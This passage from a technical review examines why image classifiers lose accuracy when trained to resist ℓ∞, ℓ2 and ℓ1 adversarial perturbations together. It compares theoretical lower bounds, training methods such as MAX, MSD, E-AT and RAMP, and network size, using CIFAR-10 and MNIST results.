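A distance check shows whether any conflict exists, but not how many errors it forces. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates that number for tasks with two classes. The method forms as many pairs as possible of images that have opposite labels and that an attacker can make identical, using each image at most once. Under attack, any classifier must misclassify at least one image in each pair, and the paper proves that some classifier makes no more errors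 than there are pairs. For 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, the unavoidable error under ℓ∞ attacks was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to many classes. They link every group of images, each from a different class, that an attacker can turn into the same picture. A classifier that may answer at random has some probability of being right about each image under attack, and within a linked group these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Finding the highest average probability under these constraints is a linear programming problem. For example, with three images of different classes, the best accuracy is 1/2 if the attacker can merge any two but not all three, because the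 classifier can choose at random between the two candidates. If the attacker can merge all three, the best accuracy is 1/3.

On CIFAR-10, the unavoidable error was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, two and four times the usual budget. The best networks with mathematically certified robustness had errors of 60% and 80% at those budgets. In a smaller experiment with planes, birds and ships, where random guessing gives an error of 67%, adversarial training could not reduce a network's error much below 60%, even though the unavoidable error at that budget was close to zero. Dai and colleagues suggested that the network family or the optimisation might be the cause, though larger networks helped only slightly.

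None of these calculations covers a union of norms, and neither does *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which derives general formulas for the best achievable error but gives explicit bounds only for attacks defined by a distance. The methods could be extended to a union, because the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues allows very general sets of reachable pictures, including a union of ℓp balls, and the linked groups of Dai and colleagues can use any such sets.

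The ℓ2 result nevertheless goes most of the way for the CIFAR-10 training images, by a step that Dai and colleagues do not take. Zero error at a budget of 2.0 means that no two training images with different labels are within 4.0 of each other in ℓ2 distance, assuming the usual scale of 0 to 1. At the usual multi-threat budgets, attacks on two images can reach the same picture only if the images are closer than that in nearly every case:

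| Attack on one image | Attack on the other | Upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between the images |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 3.48 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1.00 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ1 | 4.90 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 2.24 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 3.90 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 3.97 |

In the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 row, the most distant pair differs by 1, the full range, in a dozen values and by 8/255 in almost all the others. All three rows that mix perturbation types are below 4.0, so the training images contain no conflict between types at these budgets. Only two ℓ1 attacks could still produce the same image from different photographs, and those photographs would have to match except in a few dozen heavily altered values. Such a pair would limit robustness to ℓ1 attacks alone. A few exceptions are possible despite the reported zero, because one conflicting pair among 50,000 images raises the error by only 0.002 percentage points.

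### A conflict made worse by simple models

Capacity can matter even on Tramèr and Boneh's own artificial task. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh set α to 2 and let the strong feature x₀ be right 97.7% of the time. The ℓ1 budget is 3, and the ℓ∞ budget is 1.5η instead of the 2η of Theorem 1, so the ℓ∞ attacker can no longer completely reverse the weak features. They propose this classifier:

f(x) = sign( 3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d) )

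The classifier's only non-linear step, apart from the final sign that every linear classifier also takes, is taking the sign of x₀. This limits the damage an ℓ1 attacker can do, because pushing x₀ further once its sign has changed has no effect, and the rest of the ℓ1 budget barely changes the sum of the weak features.

The weak part of the total averages 4 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 2, and x₀ normally adds 3. The ℓ∞ attacker can remove 6 by shifting the weak features, and the ℓ1 attacker can remove 6 by turning the +3 into −3. Under either attack, the classifier stays right if the weak part is above roughly 3, which gives a union accuracy of about 66% with 3,072 features. Tramèr and Boneh claim at least 65% for 200 features or more. Their proof counts flipping x₀ as a perturbation of 2 units, but slightly more than 1 is enough, so the figure for 200 features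 is closer to 63%. This doesn't affect the argument.

No linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against an attacker who can choose either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 perturbation for each input. To prove this, Tramèr and Boneh first consider an attacker who blends the two types, using two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one third of the ℓ1 budget on the same input. This attacker can set x₀ to zero and centre the weak features on zero, which removes all information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% against the blend. They then show that, against linear classifiers, blending is no more powerful than picking the better of the two types, so the 50% limit also applies to linear classifiers when the attacker must pick one.

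On the same task, a linear specialist that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 97.7% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses the sum of the weak features is right about 97.4% of the time under the ℓ1 attack. With only linear models, the measured gap would be at least 47 points. The non-linear classifier cuts it to about 31, so at least 16 points of the apparent conflict come from the choice of model.

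Most of the remaining conflict is real. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 can be repeated with the smaller ℓ∞ budget, although Tramèr and Boneh don't do so. The two groups of attacked inputs no longer coincide, but their weak sums are only one standard deviation apart. Even the best possible classifier tells them apart only 69% of the time, so union accuracy can't exceed 69%. In this example, limited capacity therefore worsens a conflict that already exists in the data.

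It is unclear whether networks trained on photographs have the same limitation. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found their networks about as robust to blended ℓp attacks as to the union, as would be expected if the networks were roughly linear around each image. The networks may be failing to use a helpful non-linearity, but the result would look the same if no such non-linearity existed for photographs.

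### Identifying the perturbation first

Another way to avoid the compromise is to train a separate classifier for each perturbation type and choose between them. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, built a two-stage system called PROTECTOR. A first network predicts the perturbation type of an input, and a classifier trained against that type then labels the input. Maini, Chen and colleagues prove that, on a simple artificial task, inputs attacked in different norms follow different distributions, so a network can learn to tell them apart. They also argue that an attacker faces a trade-off, because disguising a perturbation as another type weakens it against the classifier that receives it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report improving on earlier adversarial training methods by more than 5% under the union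 of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

The obvious objection is that the attacker can also target the identification step. A mistake there is serious, because an ℓ1 perturbation misidentified as ℓ∞ noise goes to a specialist with almost no robustness to it. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) raised the same problem before PROTECTOR. It proposed a network that flags attacked images, called an attack that takes both the classifier and the detector into account "obvious", and then trained the detector against it.

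The identifying network doesn't always have to identify the perturbation type correctly. An untouched image, for example, lies within every budget, so any specialist that classifies it correctly will do. But when the specialists disagree, the network has to choose one that is correct, under every type of attack, so the original problem recurs in this network. Identification can be hard even without an attacker who targets this step. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a network that identifies the attack algorithm from statistics inside the classifier, and warns that some attack types may be difficult to distinguish reliably.

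A system that identifies the perturbation and then classifies the image is itself a classifier, so Theorem 1 also limits it, however good its first stage is. On the task in Theorem 1, the identifying network has no information it can use to tell the perturbation types apart. Separability therefore depends on the task, and neither Theorem 1 nor a proof of separability for one artificial task carries over to photographs. If the attacks on the whole system were strong enough, PROTECTOR's better results suggest that earlier single networks were less robust than was possible.

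### From existence to learning

The distance measurements have a serious weakness, because the artificial task of Theorem 1 would pass them too. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task with 3,072 weak features, random variation alone would make the closest two inputs with opposite labels differ by roughly 3.8 in some feature. That is about 35 times the ℓ∞ budget of 0.108, while the 0.212 measured on CIFAR-10 is less than 7 times the budget there. The sum in the two-norm test would average about 3,150, against an ℓ1 budget of 2. Some classifier is therefore perfectly robust on all 50,000 inputs, but no classifier can have a union accuracy above 50% on new ones.

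Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close images from different classes must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. But in thousands of dimensions, a finite sample will hardly ever contain two close inputs, even when the classes overlap heavily. The separation of the training images also adds little to what Tramèr and Boneh found, since their networks trained against several perturbation types fitted the training data perfectly and lost accuracy only on new images.

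Networks trained against a single threat show the same pattern. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network withstood ℓ∞ attacks on about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but 44% of test images. They blame training methods that generalise badly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, but emphasises the amount of training data. A conflict in the data distribution could also produce such a drop, so the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

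Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one certainly exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment on artificial data with two kinds of features. For the simple kind, the label alternates over five bands of values, and for the more complex kind over seven. Under small ℓ2 perturbations, adversarially trained networks relied on the simple features alone. Above a certain perturbation size, a perfectly robust classifier has to use both kinds, but adversarially trained networks fell to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The experiment involves only one norm, but a classifier robust to several perturbation types might well also have to combine features that training tends to use separately.

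Greater complexity may not help against every attack either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that making models more complex improved robustness to four gradient-based attacks, but that making them simpler could help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores. If this holds for multi-threat training, no single level of complexity would suit all threats.

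The required complexity could also be unattainable in practice. In Nakkiran's simplest example, a robust classifier only has to round each input value before adding the values up, which is as easy to compute as the sign of x₀. In another of his examples, one input value reveals the label, but a small perturbation can erase that value, and the remaining values determine the label only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no classifier that runs in a reasonable time does much better than guessing under attack. Nakkiran considers such a function unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a more realistic version that is hard only for neural networks of a certain size. In that version, a large enough network could remove the conflict.

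## How much of the gap comes from the training method?

Even if a classifier that resists several perturbation types exists, it is of no use unless training can find it. Researchers have proposed at least six ways to look for one. All six modify ordinary adversarial training, and most aim to solve this problem:

min over θ of E [ max over p in {∞, 2, 1} of max over δ in S_p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S_p is the set of perturbations within the ℓp budget. The methods differ mainly in how they approximate the two maxima and how much computation this takes. If crude training causes the multi-threat gap, better methods should shrink it even with the same network and data.

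### Running every attack: AVG and MAX

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the two simplest methods. Both attack each training image separately with every perturbation type. If L_p is the loss after the ℓp attack, they minimise

MAX: max(L∞, L₂, L₁)

AVG: (L∞ + L₂ + L₁) / 3

MAX matches the definition of union accuracy, but it discards two of the three perturbations it computes, even when their losses are almost equal. AVG uses all three, but it can reduce robustness to the hardest perturbation type while improving robustness to an easier one. In an invented example, an image has losses of 2.0 under ℓ∞, 0.2 under ℓ2 and 0.9 under ℓ1. A weight update that lowers the ℓ1 loss by 0.6 and raises the ℓ∞ loss by 0.3 lowers the average loss by 0.1 but raises the maximum loss by 0.3.

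Both methods take about three times as much compute as training against one perturbation type, and the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of types.

### One attack over all three sets: MSD

Maini and colleagues saw another fault in AVG and MAX. Each of the separate attacks searches only its own set of perturbations and ignores what the others have found. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that can change norm at every step:

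1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δ.
2. From δ, take one ℓ∞ step, one ℓ2 step and one ℓ1 step, and move each result back within its own budget.
3. Keep whichever of the three candidates has the highest loss as the new δ, and repeat.

Every intermediate perturbation therefore stays within at least one of the three budgets. Each step computes only one gradient and evaluates the loss three times to compare the candidates, so MSD takes about twice as much compute as single-threat training.

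Using the same ResNet-18 design throughout, Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. They concluded that AVG and MAX tend to produce poor compromises between the threats. On MNIST, however, MAX did better than AVG.

### One attack per batch: SAT and E-AT

The next two methods are designed to take as little computation as single-threat training. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) describes stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which picks one of the three norms at random for each batch of images and runs only the attack for that norm.

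Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, went further and dropped ℓ2 attacks altogether. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack for each batch. It chooses the ℓ1 attack with probability

err₁ / (err₁ + err∞)

where err₁ and err∞ are the network's recent error rates under the two attacks. With error rates of 90% and 50%, for example, about 64% of the batches would use ℓ1 attacks.

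The reason for leaving out ℓ2 is that a linear classifier that withstands both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also withstands any weighted average of the two. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, these averages include every ℓ2 perturbation up to a length of about 0.6, which is more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For classifiers in general, robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 perturbations up to about 0.22.

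The argument seems to hold approximately for neural networks, even though they are not linear. A ResNet-18 trained with E-AT, which uses no ℓ2 attacks, withstood them on 66.4% of images, compared with 66.0% for MAX, which includes them in training. Croce and Hein also found that MAX and MSD almost never selected ℓ2 perturbations during training, and selected ℓ∞ three to four times as often as ℓ1.

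### Pairing predictions: RAMP

In *RAMP* (2024), Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ1 attacks, meaning they trained the finished network a little further. The network lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness within a single pass through the training images. E-AT had the same problem to a lesser degree. In response, they designed RAMP to preserve the robustness that the network already has.

RAMP first selects the two norms whose specialists do worst against their own attacks. At the usual budgets these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. It then attacks each image in both norms and minimises

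L = L_max + λ · average of KL(p∞ ‖ p₁)

L_max is the MAX loss over the two norms, and p∞ and p₁ are the probabilities the network assigns to the classes after each attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p∞ and p₁ are equal and grows as they differ more. The average covers only images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, so RAMP pushes the network to give these images the same answer under the ℓ1 attack. This is called logit pairing, after the logits, the raw scores a network converts into probabilities.

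When training starts from scratch, RAMP adds a second component, gradient projection, to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. In each epoch (one pass through the training images), it trains one copy of the network on untouched images and another on attacked images. For each layer, it compares the resulting changes in the weights, g_n and g_a, by computing the cosine c of the angle between them. If c is positive, RAMP keeps c · g_n, and otherwise it keeps nothing from the untouched images. The new weights are

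old weights + β · (the part kept from g_n) + (1 − β) · g_a

with β = 0.5. Jiang and Singh measured 157 seconds per epoch for RAMP on a ResNet-18, compared with 78 for E-AT and 219 for MAX.

### Six methods on the same network

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with the first five methods, and Jiang and Singh later added RAMP. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budgets. The number after "±" is the standard deviation over three runs, or five for RAMP. The gap is the difference in percentage points from the ℓ∞ specialist's 48.1%, and training compute is relative to E-AT.

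| Method | Cost | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 3.0 | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 ± 0.8 | 8.0 |
| SAT | 1.0 | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 ± 0.7 | 7.7 |
| E-AT | 1.0 | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 ± 0.7 | 5.7 |
| MSD | 1.9 | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 4.2 |
| MAX | 2.9 | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 ± 0.7 | 4.1 |
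| RAMP (λ = 5) | 2.0 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 53.4 | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 3.5 |

The training method clearly affects the gap, which is 8.0 points with AVG and less than half that with RAMP. The 3.9-point difference between AVG and MAX is also far too large to come from chance variation between runs.

The differences among the best three are much less certain. RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over MAX is about the size of the standard deviations, and with so few runs the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points. RAMP reached 44.6% only with λ = 5. With λ = 2, the value Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments, it scored 44.0 ± 0.2%, the same as MAX, but with higher clean accuracy (82.1% versus 80.4%).

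The comparison also uses results from two laboratories. Jiang and Singh tested the final version of each network with AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein picked the most robust version saved during training and tested it with only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks. These differences probably put RAMP at a slight disadvantage. But results for the same method can differ between laboratories by more than 0.6 points. When Jiang and Singh trained a larger network with E-AT, they got a union accuracy of 44.0%, compared with the 46.4% that Croce and Hein had reported.

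The methods may end up so close together because the better ones mostly redistribute robustness between the norms and add little to the total. Their averages over the three norms differ by only 0.8 points, while union accuracy differs by 4.5. Compared with SAT, RAMP has 5.3 points more ℓ∞ robustness and 5.7 points less ℓ1 robustness. This raises union accuracy because ℓ∞ is the harder threat at these budgets.

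One would expect this pattern if all six methods lay near a single trade-off curve for this network and amount of data. It does not show that the curve is the best possible, because the methods share a network design, a training set and attacks of ten gradient steps, and any of these could limit all six.

The specialists may also have room to improve. Jiang and Singh applied gradient projection to training against ℓ∞ alone and raised the specialist's robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%. This 0.9-point gain is larger than RAMP's lead over MAX.

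### A lead that disappeared

Results from Maini and colleagues in 2020 suggested that a better attack during training helped a great deal, with MSD 12.1 points ahead of MAX on CIFAR-10. But when Croce and Hein compared the two methods two years later, MAX was ahead by 0.1 points.

Stronger testing explains part of the change. Croce and Hein retested the original MSD network with APGD and found a union accuracy of 41.4%, down from 47.0%. But MAX's union accuracy rose from 34.9% to 44.0%, even though the later test was stronger. Croce and Hein also trained their own MSD network, which reached 43.9%, 2.5 points more than the original network under the same kind of test.

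The definitions of MAX and MSD had not changed, so these gains must come from other parts of the training recipe. Croce and Hein used softplus, a smooth activation function, trained for 80 epochs and kept the most robust version of each network. They did not test how much each choice contributed. At least nine points of the apparent trade-off under MAX in 2020 therefore came from training details unrelated to combining perturbation types.

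### Three epochs of fine-tuning

Most of a specialist's weakness against other norms is easy to remove. Croce and Hein took a ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ∞, with a union accuracy of 7.7%, and fine-tuned it for three epochs with each of the five methods. Jiang and Singh repeated the experiment with RAMP, using only its logit pairing. These are the union accuracies, with standard deviations over five runs:

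| Method | Union accuracy after three epochs |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.7 |
| AVG | 40.6 ± 0.4 |
| SAT | 41.0 ± 0.3 |
| MAX | 42.2 ± 0.6 |
| E-AT | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| MSD | 42.6 ± 0.2 |
| RAMP (λ = 1.5) | 43.1 ± 0.2 |

With E-AT, the three epochs took eight minutes on one graphics processor. Accuracy against ℓ1 attacks rose from 7.7% to 48.7%, while accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. The network's ℓ1 accuracy was low at first mostly because it had never trained on ℓ1 attacks, so only the 3.8-point drop in ℓ∞ accuracy might reflect a real conflict.

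RAMP leads MSD by only half a point here, though the lead is more consistent than in training from scratch because both methods have small standard deviations. RAMP's early advantage had suggested a much larger lead. Jiang and Singh found that after one epoch, RAMP preserved 14% more union robustness than E-AT on the training images. After three epochs, its lead over E-AT on the test images was 0.9 points. The form of the pairing penalty also made little difference. Replacing the KL divergence with a squared difference gave 43.5%, and replacing it with a cosine measure gave 42.9%.

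The starting point mattered more. After three epochs of E-AT, union accuracy was 42.2% when training started from the ℓ∞ specialist, 40.3% from the ℓ1 specialist and 39.4% from the ℓ2 specialist. It was only 29.8% when the same training started from a network with no adversarial training. These differences must come from incomplete training, since the network design, data and threats were the same each time.

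Fine-tuning also raised the ℓ2 specialist's robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, from 68.6% to 70.2% after three epochs of AVG with attacks in all three norms. Training against several threats can evidently help against one of them when the original specialist still has room to improve.

### MNIST: a training failure that looked like a trade-off

The clearest case of training causing an apparent conflict comes from MNIST, where the union accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's multi-threat networks fell to about 50% once attacks no longer relied on gradients. The thresholds that masked the gradients were filters in the first layer. With the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, they had this form:

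z = max(0, a · (x − 0.3)), with a > 0

The slope of z is zero for a black pixel, so gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks cannot detect that brightening the pixel past 0.3 would help.

The filters made the network look robust during training as well as testing, because the training attacks also follow gradients. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that the ℓ∞ specialist had a lower training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, even though those networks held up much better against attacks without gradients. Hiding the gradients therefore reduced the training loss more than real robustness did. A multi-threat network needs some defence against ℓ∞, and once it has learned the thresholds for that purpose, training on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks no longer makes it more robust to them.

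Maini and colleagues found that the results of MAX and AVG depended heavily on training settings such as step sizes. Only 10% of the settings they tried for MAX gave a union accuracy above 40%, and AVG was even more sensitive. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% when tested only with gradient-based attacks, and a single gradient-free ℓ1 attack caused most of the drop in union accuracy. To get reasonable results, Maini and colleagues had to enlarge the ℓ1 budget during AVG training and restart the ℓ1 attack more often during MAX training. With MSD, about 40% of settings gave a union accuracy above 50%, and the network learned fewer threshold filters. The best MSD network reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG.

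MSD had reduced the masking but not eliminated it. Croce and Hein tested the same three networks with the full AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, and trained others with the same design:

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 90.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 45.8 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 39.4 | 59.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 |
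| AVG | 58.6 | 60.8 | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| MSD | 63.7 | 66.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| E-AT | 69.0 | 56.4 | 61.1 | 50.6 |
| SAT | 62.0 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| ℓ2 only, then five epochs of E-AT | 60.6 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 56.2 |

The lowest specialist accuracy is 70.7%, so the measured gap is 50.4 points with MAX and 14.5 with the best recipe. About 36 points of the gap under MAX therefore came from training. The methods also rank very differently than on CIFAR-10, where SAT trailed MAX. This probably has more to do with the attack used in training than with SAT's random choice of norm, because Croce and Hein used 50 steps of their stronger ℓ1 attack for SAT and E-AT.

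On MNIST, E-AT from scratch scored nine points lower than SAT against ℓ2 attacks, which fits the geometric argument behind E-AT. With budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 10 for ℓ1, the blends cover ℓ2 perturbations only up to about 1.7, while the ℓ2 budget is 2. For the fine-tuned network in the last row, Croce and Hein raised the training budgets to 0.33 for ℓ∞ and 14 for ℓ1, which extends the coverage beyond 2.

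Nobody has explained the remaining 14.5 points. The best multi-threat network withstands ℓ∞ attacks on about 61% of images, compared with 90% for the ℓ∞ specialist. The specialist can rely on simple thresholds, but a network that must also resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks needs a different defence. The unexplained gap could come from a conflict in the data, or from gradient-based training that does not yet reliably find the right features.

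### Merged weights and certified training

Another approach is to merge networks robust to different norms, rather than train one network on all the threats together. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) did this by taking weighted averages of the networks' weights. Varying the proportions shifted robustness smoothly from one norm to another, as expected if these networks lay along a trade-off curve. But some merged networks were more robust to a norm than the specialist for that norm, which is further evidence that the specialists used to measure the gap can fall short of what their network design allows.

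Certified training addresses the problem of masked gradients by producing networks for which a mathematical proof, not just the failure of some attacks, shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Tramèr and Boneh suggested extending it to several perturbation types after their experience with MNIST. They warned, though, that the guarantees were already much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training appears to give, and that covering several types would probably increase the shortfall.

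In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed a training penalty that allows such proofs for every ℓp norm with p of at least 1 at once, using the same geometry as E-AT. Two years later, they wrote that it works only for small networks and relatively small budgets, so it cannot settle whether the few points lost on CIFAR-10 are avoidable. A certificate could in principle settle this for particular networks, because true robust accuracy always lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If a multi-threat network's certified union accuracy equalled the lowest specialist's accuracy under attack, the true gap between them would be zero or less.

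### The limiting norm depends on the budgets

All the CIFAR-10 comparisons above use budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, at which ℓ∞ is the hardest threat. Jiang and Singh also trained the ResNet-18 from scratch with other budgets. These are some of their results for RAMP, in per cent:

| ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Hardest threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 | ℓ1 |
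| 4/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 60.0 | 67.4 | 58.5 | 57.4 | ℓ1 |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 | ℓ∞ |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 25.7 | 49.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 | ℓ∞ |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 | ℓ2 |

Each of the three norms is the hardest threat in at least one row. In the first row, changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, so every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation is also an allowed ℓ2 perturbation, and ℓ∞ attacks make the problem no harder. The budgets also explain why ℓ1 set the ceiling in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, where the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, and ℓ∞ set it in Croce and Hein's.

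The budgets also change how the methods compare. E-AT trails MAX by 1.6 points at the usual budgets, but by 10.1 points (25.5% against 35.6%) with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. The gap grows because E-AT trains on no ℓ2 attacks, and the geometric argument for leaving them out covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to about 0.6. Croce and Hein had recommended leaving out ℓ2 attacks only when the argument covers the whole ℓ2 budget, so they did not design E-AT for this larger budget.

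RAMP's advantage over MAX also differs between training from scratch and fine-tuning. When Jiang and Singh trained from scratch, the advantage was 2.7 points with the ℓ∞ budget at 2/255 and 1.5 points with the ℓ2 budget at 1.5. It shrank to 0.1 and 0.3 points when they fine-tuned an existing network at the same budgets.

Saying that the gap on CIFAR-10 is about four points is incomplete without the perturbation budgets. Jiang and Singh did not report specialists trained at each of the new budgets, so their results do not show how the gap changes with the budget. Union accuracy falls from 59.1% to 25.0% as the ℓ∞ budget grows, but this could be entirely because larger ℓ∞ perturbations are harder to resist, with no increase in the conflict between norms.

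## Do larger models shrink the gap?

Researchers compared the six training methods on a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. Other robust classifiers have more than twenty times as many. If a ResNet-18 is too small to resist several threats at once, a larger network should lose less robustness when trained against all of them. But larger specialists are usually more robust too, so the gap shrinks only if size helps the multi-threat network more than it helps the weakest specialist.

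### The capacity argument

To classify untouched images, a network needs a boundary that passes between the training images of different classes. To resist attacks, the boundary must also stay clear of every perturbed version of those images, so it may need many more bends. Mądry and colleagues therefore argued that robustness requires more capacity, and tested this by training networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful, while others gained some robustness only by losing accuracy on untouched images.

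*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported a similar trend for networks between half and twice their normal size. Adversarially trained networks became steadily more robust to single-step attacks as they grew, but the trend had exceptions for attacks with several steps.

Neither study trained networks against several perturbation types, so neither shows that a multi-threat network needs more capacity than one trained against a single type. The argument could extend to that case, though. A boundary that avoids the ℓ∞ perturbations of an image may still cut through its ℓ1 perturbations, and it may need more bends to avoid both. A multi-threat network may also need separate features for each threat, which a small network may not have room for.

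Tramèr and Boneh's multi-threat networks fitted their training images perfectly. This is also some evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, because a network too small for its task should struggle even on those images. A larger network could only have done better by generalising better from the same images.

### Smoothness and the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem that links size to smoothness. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n training examples of d values each, and the labels contain some random noise. Suppose also that it fits them better than the noise should allow, by a margin ε, so it must have memorised part of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of Euclidean distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, in the form that *Four Extensions of the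 Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives,

L ≥ ε / (2⁹√c) · √( nd / (p · log(60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) )

W limits the size of the parameters, J limits how strongly the output depends on them, and c describes the distribution of the inputs. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, L must be at least ε√(nd/p), so a smooth fit needs about nd parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function and assumes isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution under which such a function has nearly the same value on most inputs. Because the function varies so little, the chance that it matches the noise well enough is at most about 2·exp(−ε²nd / (10⁴cL²)). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p · log(60WJ/ε)) different functions. One of them can match the noise only if this number is large enough to offset that small chance, and solving for L gives the bound. *A Law of Robustness beyond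 Isoperimetry* (2022) later removed the isoperimetry assumption.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, so √(nd/p) is about 3.7 for a ResNet-18 and 0.9 for a network with 193 million parameters. The theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is smaller for the larger network, but it is very weak for both. If c is about 1, the constant in front of √(nd/p) is at most 1/512, so the bound is below 0.01 even for the ResNet-18 and doesn't show that either network is too small.

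The theorem also has little bearing on robustness to several perturbation types at once. Within the valid range of pixel values, the usual ℓ∞ perturbations have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, and the usual ℓ1 perturbations at most 3.5. A function smooth enough to withstand every Euclidean perturbation of length up to 3.5 would therefore resist all three types. But that is seven times the usual ℓ2 budget, and far more than union robustness requires. The theorem gives a minimum network size for a smooth fit, but it does not guarantee that training a network of that size will find one. The same minimum applies to specialists, so we can't use it to predict whether the gap will shrink.

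### Higher union accuracy, wider gap

The largest networks with published multi-threat results were first trained for robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations, then fine-tuned for three epochs. The largest of these, WideResNet-70-16, has roughly 270 million parameters. WideResNets are residual networks with extra-wide layers, and the two numbers in their names give the depth and the widening factor.

In the table, the ℓ∞ accuracies of the starting networks and the E-AT union accuracy for ResNet-18 come from Croce and Hein. The other union accuracies come from Jiang and Singh. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budgets, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

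| Starting network | Extra images | ℓ∞ specialist | Union, E-AT | Gap, E-AT | Union, RAMP | Gap, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 48.1 | 42.2 | 5.9 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 50.9 | 41.6 | 9.3 | 43.3 | 7.6 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | no | 56.6 | 45.1 | 11.5 | 46.9 | 9.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, weaker specialist | yes | 59.1 | 47.9 | 11.2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, stronger specialist | yes | 62.9 | 50.5 | 12.4 | 52.9 | 10.0 |
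| WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 65.6 | 51.6 | 14.0 | 53.3 | 12.3 |

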